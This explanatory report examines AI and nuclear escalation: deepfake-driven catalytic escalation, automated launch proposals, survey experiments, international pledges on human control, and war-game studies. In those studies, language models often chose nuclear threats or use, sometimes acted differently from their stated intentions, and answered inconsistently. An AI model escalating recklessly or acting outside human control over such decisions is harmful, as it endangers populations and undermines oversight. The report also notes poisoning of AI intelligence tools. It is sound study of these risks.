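In an article for the Modern War Institute, Johnson traces the idea of catalytic escalation to Cold War fears that a small nuclear power might draw the United States and the Soviet Union into war. That never happened, but he thinks it has become more plausible because cyber tools, AI and drones give weaker states and terrorist groups cheap ways to deceive a government.

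His real example involved no AI. In 2016 a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister responded on Twitter with a reminder that his country had nuclear weapons too. The matter ended when Israel's defence ministry said the report was false. The episode shows that a crude fake can fool a senior official, and that a denial can work quickly when the two countries are not already in a crisis.

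Johnson imagines three scenarios involving deception. In the first, a group hacks two rivals so that each blames the other. In the second, someone floods the internet with false satellite images of nuclear missile trucks on the move. In the third, a state has hackers make a deepfake (a realistic AI-generated video) of another country's generals planning a first strike, then leaks it into a rival's AI-assisted intelligence system.

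A fake has to get past several checks before it can start a war. The targeted government would compare the images with those from its own satellites, listen for matching radio traffic and perhaps call the other side. Johnson accepts that software might expose the fake or diplomats might convincingly deny it. His argument is strongest for a fake that arrives during a crisis, when leaders already expect the worst and have little time to check.

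Public anger is another possible route. After a terrorist attack in Indian-administered Kashmir in 2019, false stories and doctored images spread on social media during an Indian election campaign. Johnson believes they increased the pressure for retaliation against Pakistan. He doesn't show that AI produced them, and the attack would have caused outrage without them. Governments can resist such pressure. In 2016, after an international tribunal ruled against China over the South China Sea, Beijing censored social media posts that called for war with the Philippines. This fits Singer's account of leaders who protect their freedom to decide.

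AI has therefore mostly made existing kinds of deception easier and more convincing. This could still matter, because a small group may now be able to carry out a deception that once required a state's intelligence service.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is the closest recent case to the one these theories describe. In SIPRI's *Nuclear risks grow as new arms race looms* (2025), the researcher Matt Korda warned that the combination of strikes on military sites linked to nuclear forces and disinformation from third parties had risked turning a conventional conflict into a nuclear crisis.

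A year later, SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) gave more detail and a calmer assessment. It states that India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear-related roles, but that both sides took steps to avoid escalation. The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, quotes SIPRI as calling these steps "deliberate" but also warning that a future clash could become nuclear quickly and unexpectedly.

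No documented part of this crisis depends on AI. Korda did not say that AI produced the disinformation. In a separate passage of the 2025 release, Dan Smith, then SIPRI's director, warns that AI could raise the risk of nuclear war by speeding up decisions, but he is discussing the new arms race in general. Asianet Newsable (2026) reports that SIPRI's yearbook describes the first known use of cyber operations in an India-Pakistan armed conflict, but cyber operations need not involve AI. Singer writes that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online, but does not link this to May 2025. Some of the false material that month may well have been AI-generated, but none of these accounts shows that it influenced a decision about nuclear weapons.

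The case also fits catalytic escalation only loosely. SIPRI does not name the third parties or suggest that they wanted a nuclear war, and India and Pakistan had their own reasons to fight.

The crisis is mixed evidence about escalation in general. It confirms that a nuclear-armed state will strike bases with probable nuclear roles during a limited war, which should worry anyone who trusts the red-line reading. But both governments held back under those conditions, apparently because they wanted to keep the war conventional. Their restraint supports the view that politics matters more than tools, although the crisis does not show how close they came to failing.

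### When rivals mean different things by deterrence

India and Pakistan were able to recognise each other's restraint. Zatsepina argues that Russia and Western states may find this harder because they understand deterrence differently, and that AI could make this difference more dangerous.

In Western usage, deterrence mostly means threatening a response so that an opponent does not act. The usual Russian term, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back". It includes active steps in peace and war, and combines nuclear forces with conventional missiles, diplomacy and information campaigns. Russia's 2024 nuclear policy also aims to keep an opponent uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation. A Russian planner might therefore regard moving missiles and issuing a vague threat as a way to prevent a war, while a Western analyst might read the same acts as preparation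 for one.

Zatsepina worries that software could build in such a misreading. Suppose a Western warning tool assumes that a state makes these moves in 50 per cent of cases when it is preparing to attack and in 5 per cent when it is not. If the tool put the chance of attack at 5 per cent beforehand, the moves raise its estimate to about 34 per cent. But if Russia actually makes such moves in 40 per cent of crises in which it has no plan to attack, the correct estimate is about 6 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how a tool could process every signal correctly and still be badly wrong because its designers misunderstood the other side. A Russian tool built on Russian assumptions could misread the Western reaction in the same way.

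A planning tool could be built on a mistaken assumption about an adversary's strategy. For example, some Western analysts believe that Russia hopes to exploit its wider range of low-yield nuclear weapons, because the United States could not respond in kind. Michael Kofman and Anya Fink find that Russian strategy instead rests on the belief that Americans have less at stake than Russians in a war near Russia's borders. A tool that adopted the first view might recommend more low-yield weapons, which would not change Russia's view of the stakes.

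Russian military thought also includes "reflexive control", the practice of feeding an opponent selected information so that it chooses what Russia wants. An AI tool that takes in large amounts of public material would be a natural target. The method could easily misfire, since whoever plants the information would have to guess how it will affect an unfamiliar model's output.

Zatsepina's argument concerns ideas rather than what Russia has put into operation. She quotes experts at a Russian defence ministry research centre who in 2021 called for AI to analyse the situation for decisions on nuclear forces, with officials keeping the final say. The quote is evidence of interest in using AI this way, but it does not show that Russia has adopted it.

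People already misread each other's doctrine without computers, so this is again mainly a difference of degree. Software could make such errors worse by hiding an assumption inside a model and repeating it in every assessment. It could also make them easier to correct. An analyst's picture of Russia may never be written down, but a team can run a tool twice, once with Western assumptions and once with Russian ones, and see whether the answer changes. Zatsepina cites scholars who suggest using AI to explore an adversary's motives and red lines. In the invented example, the two runs would give 34 and 6 per cent, and a commander who saw both figures would know that the alarm depended on a theory about Russia and not on the satellite data.

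## What have experiments shown about AI in nuclear crises?

Arguments about AI and escalation are mostly deductive, but there is also experimental evidence. Researchers have asked politicians and the public how they would respond to a nuclear threat if a computer controlled the launch, and have put language models in command of imaginary nuclear powers. The surveys suggest that automation can make a nuclear threat somewhat more effective. In the simulations, language models chose nuclear threats fairly often, but their answers depended heavily on the rules of the game and the wording of the prompt.

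### Why giving up control could make a threat believable

If Russia invaded a small NATO member and threatened to respond to any NATO intervention with a nuclear attack, the alliance's leaders might assume Russia was bluffing, because they could retaliate in kind. The long-standing norm against using nuclear weapons is another reason to doubt the threat.

Schelling's answer was commitment, which means giving up the ability to back out. In the game of chicken, a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) lists several ways a nuclear-armed leader could do something similar, such as letting junior commanders launch, putting the weapons on hair-trigger alert, or making a public threat that would be embarrassing to abandon. In each case, someone still has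 to decide to launch and may refuse to start a suicidal war. A computer would not weigh the consequences unless programmed to.

A simple model shows why this might work even on a sceptical opponent. Let p be the chance that the threatener attacks, N the cost of a nuclear attack to the target, and Y the cost of giving way. Giving way looks cheaper to the target when:

p > Y ÷ N

Suppose N is 1,000 and Y is 50, so the target gives way if it thinks the chance of attack is above 5 per cent. If it thinks a human leader would carry out the threat only 1 per cent of the time, it resists. Then the leader announces that a computer will launch automatically. The target thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the system is switched on, and expects it to work 99 per cent of the time if it is. The total chance of attack is now about 11 per cent, so the target gives way. Schwartz and Horowitz also argue,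 without using numbers, that the threat can work even if the target isn't certain the launch is automated, as long as it finds the claim believable enough.

Automating a threat can make the other government back down only if that government knows about the automation and is still able to yield, which neither side can do if both have automated their threats.

### The Estonia experiment

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea on British participants with a story set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision to launch. In the other, an AI system will launch the nuclear attack automatically if Russia's warning sensors detect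 a NATO attack, and British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the system is on.

Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this red line. They also said whether they would support British participation in an attack that crossed it.

| | First public survey | Second public survey | Members of parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date and sample | September 2023; 800 people | February 2024; about 1,060 people | October 2024; 117 MPs |
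| Versions each person read | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Perceived chance of Russian nuclear use | 12.3 percentage points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39% in both versions |
| Support for crossing the red line | Lower with automation | No statistically significant difference | About 9 points lower with automation |
| Perceived risk of a nuclear accident | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

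In the first survey, 20 per cent of people strongly opposed crossing the red line when a computer controlled the launch, compared with 10.9 per cent when Putin did. People who read the computer version were told outright that a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that statement from the later surveys because a real system might have an override, and the effect on people's willingness to back down became too small to distinguish from chance in the second public sample.

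They had also expected automation to work against Russia by making people feel more threatened, more willing to spend on defence and less willing to give up Britain's own nuclear weapons. It did none of these things to a significant degree. One likely reason is that any explicit nuclear threat alarmed people so much that their views could not shift much further.

The MPs' answers fit the theory least well, and they matter most because politicians are closer to the real decision. According to the theory, automation makes people back down by making them more certain that the attack will come. The MPs backed down more often, but they did not think an attack any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, and preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or the MPs may have thought it easier to explain a retreat to voters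 if they could blame an unprecedented machine. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment tested neither. The effect is also small in absolute terms, since nine per cent of 117 MPs is ten or eleven people.

The MPs had read that an automatic system was switched on and would fire at the first sign of a NATO strike. Taken literally, this makes nuclear use almost certain. Since the figure was only 39 per cent, the MPs must have doubted that the system would work or was really on, or suspected that Putin had kept a way to stop it. If confirmation from two countries' intelligence agencies could not convince them, a Russian announcement would probably be even less convincing.

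The experiment measured only how the target of a threat might react, not whether a leader would hand over control, and Schwartz and Horowitz accept that leaders may be very reluctant to do so. They oppose such systems as dangerous and worry that an aggressor might be tempted to use them. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), which they wrote for a wider audience, contrasts this offensive use with the defensive purpose of the Soviet Perimeter system.

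### The proposal for an American dead hand

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), the American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that Russian and Chinese modernisation was rapidly shortening the time that American leaders would have to react to an attack. They suggested that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) noted "some eerie similarities" between their proposal and Perimeter.

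They described the design more fully five years later, in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. After an election, the new president would go through a range of possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. The system would have two settings. On manual, it would process warning data faster and show the president the pre-chosen response that best fitted the attack. On automatic, it would detect incoming weapons, match the attack to one of the scenarios and authorise the response without human approval. During a crisis, the president could switch it to automatic and tell the adversary.

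Lowther and McGiffin are right that presidents are badly prepared. By their account, presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises and would first face the decision during a real attack. But a president could rehearse and record preferences without AI, so the lack of preparation supports the planning sessions, not the automatic setting.

They also argue that their design gives AI no authority to decide, because the president has already decided. This is only partly true. The president would have chosen a response to an imagined attack, but the software would judge whether a real attack was under way and which imagined one it resembled, and that judgement is most of the decision when the data are ambiguous.

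**Error** is the most obvious objection. A reply in War on the Rocks called the 2019 proposal "a recipe for disaster", partly because it was too optimistic about what automated systems could do. Unlike Perimeter, which reportedly waited for nuclear explosions and left the launch to a crew, the American system would respond to weapons still in flight, so a false warning could trigger it.

A system left on automatic for a 30-day crisis would have had about an 18 per cent chance of encountering a serious false alarm at the rate they occurred in 1979 and 1980. Lowther and McGiffin would guard against this by having several differently designed algorithms check each piece of data and requiring a person to step in if they disagreed. This safeguard would probably have stopped the false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 if the algorithms had read the sensors directly, because the sensors showed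 no attack.

However, the safeguard works against the purpose of the system. An enemy trying to destroy the American leadership would probably also jam or blind some of the sensors. The algorithms might then disagree, and the system would wait for a person who could be dead. Its designers could let it fire on partial agreement, but this would make a false launch more likely.

It is difficult for a government to prove that its system is on automatic, because outsiders can't see the setting. A president could announce that it was on automatic and quietly leave it on manual, gaining most of the deterrent effect with none of the risk of an automatic launch. An adversary could work this out too. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a government could make its claim more believable with a demonstration, a public statement or a private message. A demonstration can show that the software works on the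 day of the test, but not that anyone has switched it on in a crisis. Letting the adversary inspect the system would be more convincing, but would also reveal how to attack it.

**Sabotage** becomes more attractive the more seriously a rival takes an automatic threat. The rival then has good reason to hack the system's software, jam its sensors or cut its links before doing anything else. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that hackers could try to block retaliation or to start a war between other countries. Even a defensive intrusion is dangerous if the system treats a lost connection as evidence of attack, because trying to disable it might trigger retaliation.

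The Estonia experiment provides little support for the American proposal, although both involve automated launch. It tested a threat to use nuclear weapons first, which is hard to believe because carrying it out seems irrational. A threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack is much easier to believe, even without automation. An American dead hand would mainly address a different risk, that nobody would survive to give the order, and submarines and airborne command posts already reduce that risk without automating the decision.

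### Early studies of language models in war games

Simulations with language models instead test what the models themselves recommend. A researcher describes a crisis in text and asks the model to choose an action. In longer games, the researcher's program works out the result and prompts the model again.

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran war games in which AI models played invented countries. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the models in these games escalated, some entered arms races, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

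Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China without nuclear options. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. Jensen and colleagues describe the same finding more cautiously, writing that the models "can be" more aggressive. The models also failed to meaningfully reflect differences between opponents, which would be a serious fault if they were used as advisers.

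These results are now mainly of historical interest, because companies have replaced the models several times. Payne also criticises such studies for relying on single decisions or very simple games, in which a country cannot build a reputation or learn from its opponent's earlier moves.

### Payne's nuclear tournament

Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, designed a longer game for three models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

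On every turn, each model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. Both sides moved at once. The actions came from a 30-step ladder that ran from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave the models only verbal descriptions of the steps, not their numerical values. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe by accident, and the opponent could not tell when this had happened.

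At least one side used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent of the games reached the level of threatening an all-out attack. The next table shows how often each model reached these levels. Each model appeared 14 times, counting its game against a copy of itself as two appearances.

| Model | Used nuclear weapons at any level | Threatened all-out attack or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
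|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column represents only three events. Gemini chose all-out war once, by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but Payne explains in the main text that the accident rule had raised less extreme choices to that level. Those choices, one a wider nuclear campaign and the other a final nuclear warning, were still not restrained. Some of Payne's footnotes wrongly describe all-out war as GPT-5.2's own choice.

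Deadlines made the largest difference to GPT-5.2. In games without a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances and lost every game against another model. In games that had to end by a set turn, it used them in all eight appearances and won six of its eight games against other models. A safety test that used only open-ended scenarios would therefore have made GPT-5.2 look much more cautious than it was under a deadline. Claude, by contrast, won all six of its games against other models without a deadline but only two of six with one.

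The deadline may not be the whole explanation. Payne built deadlines into particular scenarios, some of which also involved regime survival or fear of a first strike, so he could not fully separate the effect of time from that of higher stakes. A cleaner test would be to run the same crisis twice and change only the deadline.

Threats usually failed to make the opponent back down. After a nuclear-level action, whether a threat or actual use, the other side de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight steps that involved a concession. The most accommodating choice any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7 per cent of all actions.

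The game's rules make these results less surprising. The side that chose the more severe action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so conceding usually moved a side closer to defeat. The game counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn, so a model could launch everything and still win. A real government would have to expect retaliation from the submarines it had missed. The tournament shows that models will use nuclear weapons in a game that can reward it, but it is much weaker evidence of what they would recommend if every nuclear attack had realistic consequences.

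Payne describes Claude as a "calculating hawk", Gemini as a "madman" and GPT-5.2 as "Jekyll and Hyde". The labels are easy to remember, but 14 appearances are too few to show that the models have such stable characters. He thinks GPT-5.2 may be cautious because people gave higher ratings to its less aggressive answers during training. If so, training raised its threshold for escalation but did not rule escalation out. He acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can check this.

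### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, published a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions put to many models. It has 151 scenarios, half about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by varying the country the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They then gave each prompt five times to each of eight American and Chinese models.

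Each escalation question had five possible answers: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a threat of nuclear force, and the use of nuclear force. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the answers each time because the order can affect which one a model picks. The questions had no right answers, so the benchmark measures models' tendencies rather than their competence.

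The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of responses, with Baidu's ERNIE the lowest and Zhipu's GLM the highest. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Jensen and colleagues see this as consistent with the norm against nuclear use, but worry that software that suggests nuclear threats so readily could make them seem normal.

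Which country the model advised affected its answers more than the added pressure did. Averaged across the models, 31 per cent of answers were nuclear when the model advised North Korea, compared with 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this difference could reflect real policy. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and in a small sample of answers for China, a quarter mentioned the country's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But a planner who asked a model to predict North Korea's next move might get a stereotype from the model's training data, and the benchmark cannot separate stereotypes from real policy.

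Sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. They made no significant difference for the other five models.

The most important result for anyone thinking of using these models is that they often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five of a model's answers to an escalation prompt matched only 43 per cent of the time. In 24 per cent of cases, the same model gave a nuclear answer on some attempts and a non-nuclear answer on others. Consistency ranged from 25 per cent of prompts for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Gemini also chose nuclear use more often than any other model.

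A single test could miss advice that a headquarters might get through repeated use. If a model suggests a nuclear threat on one attempt in five, and five officers each ask it the same question, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one of them gets that answer. An officer who already favours a threat could keep asking until the model suggested one, then present the result as independent advice.

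The benchmark is also limited because two people wrote all the scenarios, every prompt was in English, and no human experts answered the same questions for comparison. Its multiple-choice format leaves out much of what an adviser would say. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19 per cent of the escalation answers. Most of the alternatives they gave resembled one of the listed options with conditions attached, such as diplomacy backed by pressure, so the models probably did not have very different preferences that the list left out.

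### Why the results differ so much

Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It used nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its appearances in Payne's tournament, but chose to use them in less than 2 per cent of its answers to the benchmark. Part of the gap arises because a game contains many decisions. If a model had a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, independently of the others, it would use them at least once in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games, the average length in the tournament. The rest of the gap probably comes from the rules, the deadlines and an opponent that was also escalating.

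The tournament and the benchmark don't show whether newer versions are more restrained, because neither study ran two versions of one model under the same rules. Claude Sonnet 4 used nuclear weapons in 12 of its 14 appearances in the tournament, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose to in the benchmark, but the difference could come from the test or the model. Payne does see continuity between versions. In an earlier experiment with simple games of cooperation and betrayal, he and a colleague found Google's model ruthless, OpenAI's cooperative and Anthropic's flexible, much like their successors in the nuclear tournament. That is suggestive, but it compares different games as well as different versions.

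### What can simulated crises tell us about real ones?

Nuclear history gives a rough check on Payne's results. If real crises between nuclear-armed states had the same 95 per cent rate of nuclear use as his games, there would have been about a one in 8,000 chance of getting through the Cuban Missile Crisis, the 1999 Kargil War between India and Pakistan, and their fighting in May 2025 without nuclear use. Payne points out that we may have been lucky, and that 80 years is a short record. Luck could explain that record if the risk per crisis were 10 or 20 per cent, but hardly if it were 95 per cent. His scenarios may be harsher than those crises, but the more likely explanation for the difference is that language models in a game do not behave like frightened leaders.

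The results of these simulations may not carry over to real crises. The prompts describe fictional countries and clear ways to win, so a model can treat the task as a game or a story. Models also learn from texts about war, including Cold War writings that treated small nuclear weapons as usable and thrillers whose plots depend on escalation. Payne suggests that the norm against nuclear use may depend partly on fear, which a model has no evident way to feel. A simulation may therefore reflect what people have written about nuclear war more than what they would do in one.

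No state is known to use these models in nuclear decisions, and Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make them. A military system would have its own instructions, secret documents and restrictions on its answers, and Jensen and colleagues warn that it could behave quite differently from the basic models they tested. It might be more cautious, but it might also be less cautious, particularly if it were instructed to help the user win.

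The strongest reason to take the simulations seriously is that language models are already entering military work. Samotin (2026), from the US Military Academy, notes that armed forces increasingly use AI to support decisions, including in the American war against Iran, where the Maven platform reportedly used Claude. These uses were not nuclear planning, but a model that helps staff compare conventional options could shape their view of a crisis long before anyone mentions nuclear weapons. When a model is used to advise staff, it matters less whether it imitates real leaders. If its recommendations change with a deadline, or from one attempt to the next, it is unreliable even if the test that showed this was artificial. A test of the actual system would still be much better evidence.

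Researchers also want to use simulations to learn about nuclear war itself. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay argues that nuclear theory rests on very little evidence: a few crises, some theoretical models and a limited number of war games. Software could run a scenario hundreds of times under different conditions to show which assumptions lead to disaster. He sees this as a way to explore possible events, not to predict them.

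Keay thinks that abstract games like Payne's offer limited insight into real escalation, so he uses more specific scenarios, including a war over Taiwan in 2030 and a wider war involving China and Russia in 2035. He gives the model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from human war games, and makes it weigh escalation against restraint. In his simulations, states tend to use nuclear weapons first when they are about to lose a conventional campaign, well before their survival is in doubt. The attacks are usually limited, and most of the wars end in stalemate or bargaining.

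This design is more realistic, and its results are less sensational than Payne's. Keay also reports that exercises with human players led him to similar conclusions, but this agreement is weaker evidence because the model had been given lessons from human war games. His article gives no figures for how often each outcome occurred, so its results are hard to compare with those of the other studies.

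Running a simulation many times measures the model's tendencies more precisely, but it adds no evidence from real crises. If a model wrongly portrays leaders as accepting defeat calmly, a thousand runs will repeat the error. Simulations are more useful for finding possibilities that planners missed, because a single run can raise one, and people can then look for evidence elsewhere.

The larger gap is that these simulations leave out the person who would read the advice. An officer might dismiss a model's nuclear threat as absurd or accept it because of automation bias. Samotin writes that evidence on how armed forces interact with AI is still limited. Jensen and colleagues recommend giving the same scenarios to human experts and testing whether a model's advice changes their decisions. A useful experiment would give a model to some teams of officers but not others, run the same crisis with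 and without a deadline, and count how often each team chose a nuclear option.

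## What does human control of nuclear weapons require, and what have states agreed?

Six of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly accepted that people should control the use of nuclear weapons. No treaty requires this, and much of the wording of their statements concerns only the final decision. A president could keep that decision and still depend on software for nearly everything known about an attack. In a fuller sense, human control means that a person can understand, refuse and stop an action.

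### What have states promised?

In July 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a working paper to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises those three, China and Russia as nuclear-weapon states. The three promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. This could cover warning and intelligence as well as the launch order, because both can inform a decision. Shanahan notes that the passage does not mention AI. It also does not define which actions are critical. Three years later, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a SIPRI report, found that no state had fully explained which actions are.

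The United States tried to get more governments to accept the sentence by putting it in the draft of its 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The final version does not mention nuclear weapons. According to Su and colleagues, officials from states without nuclear weapons had worried in private that the sentence might make it seem legitimate for a human to order a nuclear attack.

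In September 2024, a summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) produced a Blueprint for Action, a non-binding text that includes "maintaining human control and involvement" in nuclear decision-making. France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States endorsed it. The endorsement was notable for Pakistan, which had mostly discussed military AI without reference to nuclear weapons.

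President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed on 16 November 2024 to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This brought in China, but the wording is narrower than in 2022 because it does not cover the information on which a leader bases that decision. The agreement is also non-binding, and Shanahan doubted that anyone could know whether later administrations would follow through. One early sign of continuity came in March 2025, after Donald Trump had replaced Biden, when the commander of STRATCOM told the Senate that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans".

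American legislation is narrower still. In 2023, members of Congress introduced a bill to bar federal spending on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapons system. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 contains a statement of policy that, according to the Federation of American Scientists, any use of AI in strategic deterrence must preserve the need for "positive human actions" when the armed forces carry out the president's decisions. This statement is part of a law, but it does not cut off funding, as the 2023 bill would, or cover how the president reaches a decision.

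### What did the General Assembly ask for?

The UN General Assembly first took up AI in nuclear command in 2025. Mexico proposed the resolution, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The official record of the draft, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (United Nations, 2025), lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as the other original sponsors.

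In the final text, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), dated 1 December, the UN General Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that contain AI. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to tell other governments voluntarily how they carry out these policies. Each main request includes the phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", which partly meets the objection that defeated the 2023 sentence.

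The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. The result had been much the same in the Assembly's disarmament committee a few weeks earlier. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports 115 votes in favour, 8 against and 44 abstentions there.

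RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* summarises the governments' differing reasons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States complained that the text ignored the benefits AI might bring to nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. Russia wanted the nuclear-armed states to discuss the matter among themselves first. Pakistan thought the resolution overlooked both risks outside nuclear command and differences in how much each state discloses. On a companion resolution about military AI in general, Klare quotes the American delegation's warning against "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology".

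The complaint about benefits is partly accurate, since the resolution mentions AI's potential to help verify disarmament but not its potential to improve missile warning. But the resolution does not call for removing AI from nuclear command, so a government could comply and still use AI there. A vote against it does not cancel the promises of 2022 and 2024, but does suggest that governments that accept human control as a principle are reluctant to let other states define what it involves or ask how they apply it. RSIS similarly suspects that the nuclear-armed states were guarding against new expectations, even though the resolution is not legally binding. Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* describes the resolution as a cautious step limited by rivalry and uneven commitments.

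States made further statements in 2026 but found little common ground. The NPT review conference ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). The five recognised nuclear-weapon states could have used the conference to confirm the principle of human control together. The General Assembly had put AI in nuclear command on its agenda again for the autumn session. On 19 October, during that session, the Indian delegate Manish Tewari told the Assembly's disarmament committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

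In December, 75 states at the first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons fully under human control. ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting.

| Date | Text | Nuclear-armed states that support it | What people should control | Legal force |
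|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Working paper for the NPT conference | France, UK, US | Actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | None |
| September 2024 | REAIM Blueprint for Action | France, Pakistan, UK, US | Nuclear decision-making | None |
| November 2024 | Biden-Xi agreement | China, US | The decision to use nuclear weapons | None |
| Fiscal year 2025 | US defence authorisation act | US | Carrying out the president's decisions | Statement of policy within a law |
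| December 2025 | General Assembly resolution | None | Nuclear command systems | None |
| October 2026 | Statement to the UN | India | The decision to use nuclear weapons | None |

### Which nuclear-armed states have made no pledge?

Russia, Israel and North Korea have made no clear official pledge. Su and colleagues also put India in this group in October 2025, when the Indian debate was mainly among retired officers and academics. India left the group a year later with Tewari's statement.

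Russia has come closest of the remaining three. Sergei Karakaev, who commands its land-based nuclear missiles, said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", because his forces had not fully studied the AI they were introducing even for routine work. He added that such powerful weapons need constant human attention. Western studies also find broad support among Russian experts for keeping people in charge. But Karakaev's judgement that replacement is impractical rests on the current state of the technology, and he could change it as the technology improves. In talks on conventional autonomous weapons, Russia has called it inappropriate even to discuss "forms and degrees of human involvement".

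A pledge about nuclear command would be awkward for Israel because its government does not admit to having nuclear weapons. North Korea's law on "automatic" retaliation appears to conflict with human control.

### What would a rule requiring human approval allow?

Imagine four countries that each require a person to approve any nuclear launch. In the first, AI detects an attack, chooses a response and sends the launch order itself. In the second, AI recommends a nuclear strike and the president has two minutes to approve it. In the third, AI reads the incoming intelligence and selects what the president sees. In the fourth, AI only predicts which radar parts will need replacing.

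| What the AI does | Does the rule allow it? | Can a person understand, refuse and stop the action? |
|---|---|---|
| Launches the weapons | No | No |
| Recommends a strike, with two minutes to approve | Yes | The president can refuse, but can barely examine the evidence |
| Filters what the president sees | Yes | The president can refuse, but may not know what is missing |
| Supports maintenance | Yes | Yes, engineers usually have days or weeks |

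The rule excludes only the first country's system. It rightly allows the fourth, but it also allows the second and third, which are not as harmless.

In the second country, suppose the recommendation rests on a satellite warning, and an independent report from a radar station takes three minutes to get. Even a careful and sceptical president can't get that report before the time to decide runs out. Refusing would be the only safe answer to doubtful evidence, but it would feel like gambling with the country's survival. Better training wouldn't help, because the president lacks the time to use it.

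Such pressure has causes besides AI. In Blair's timetable for the existing American system, the president has only about seven minutes to deliberate, and a rule requiring human approval does not add to that time.

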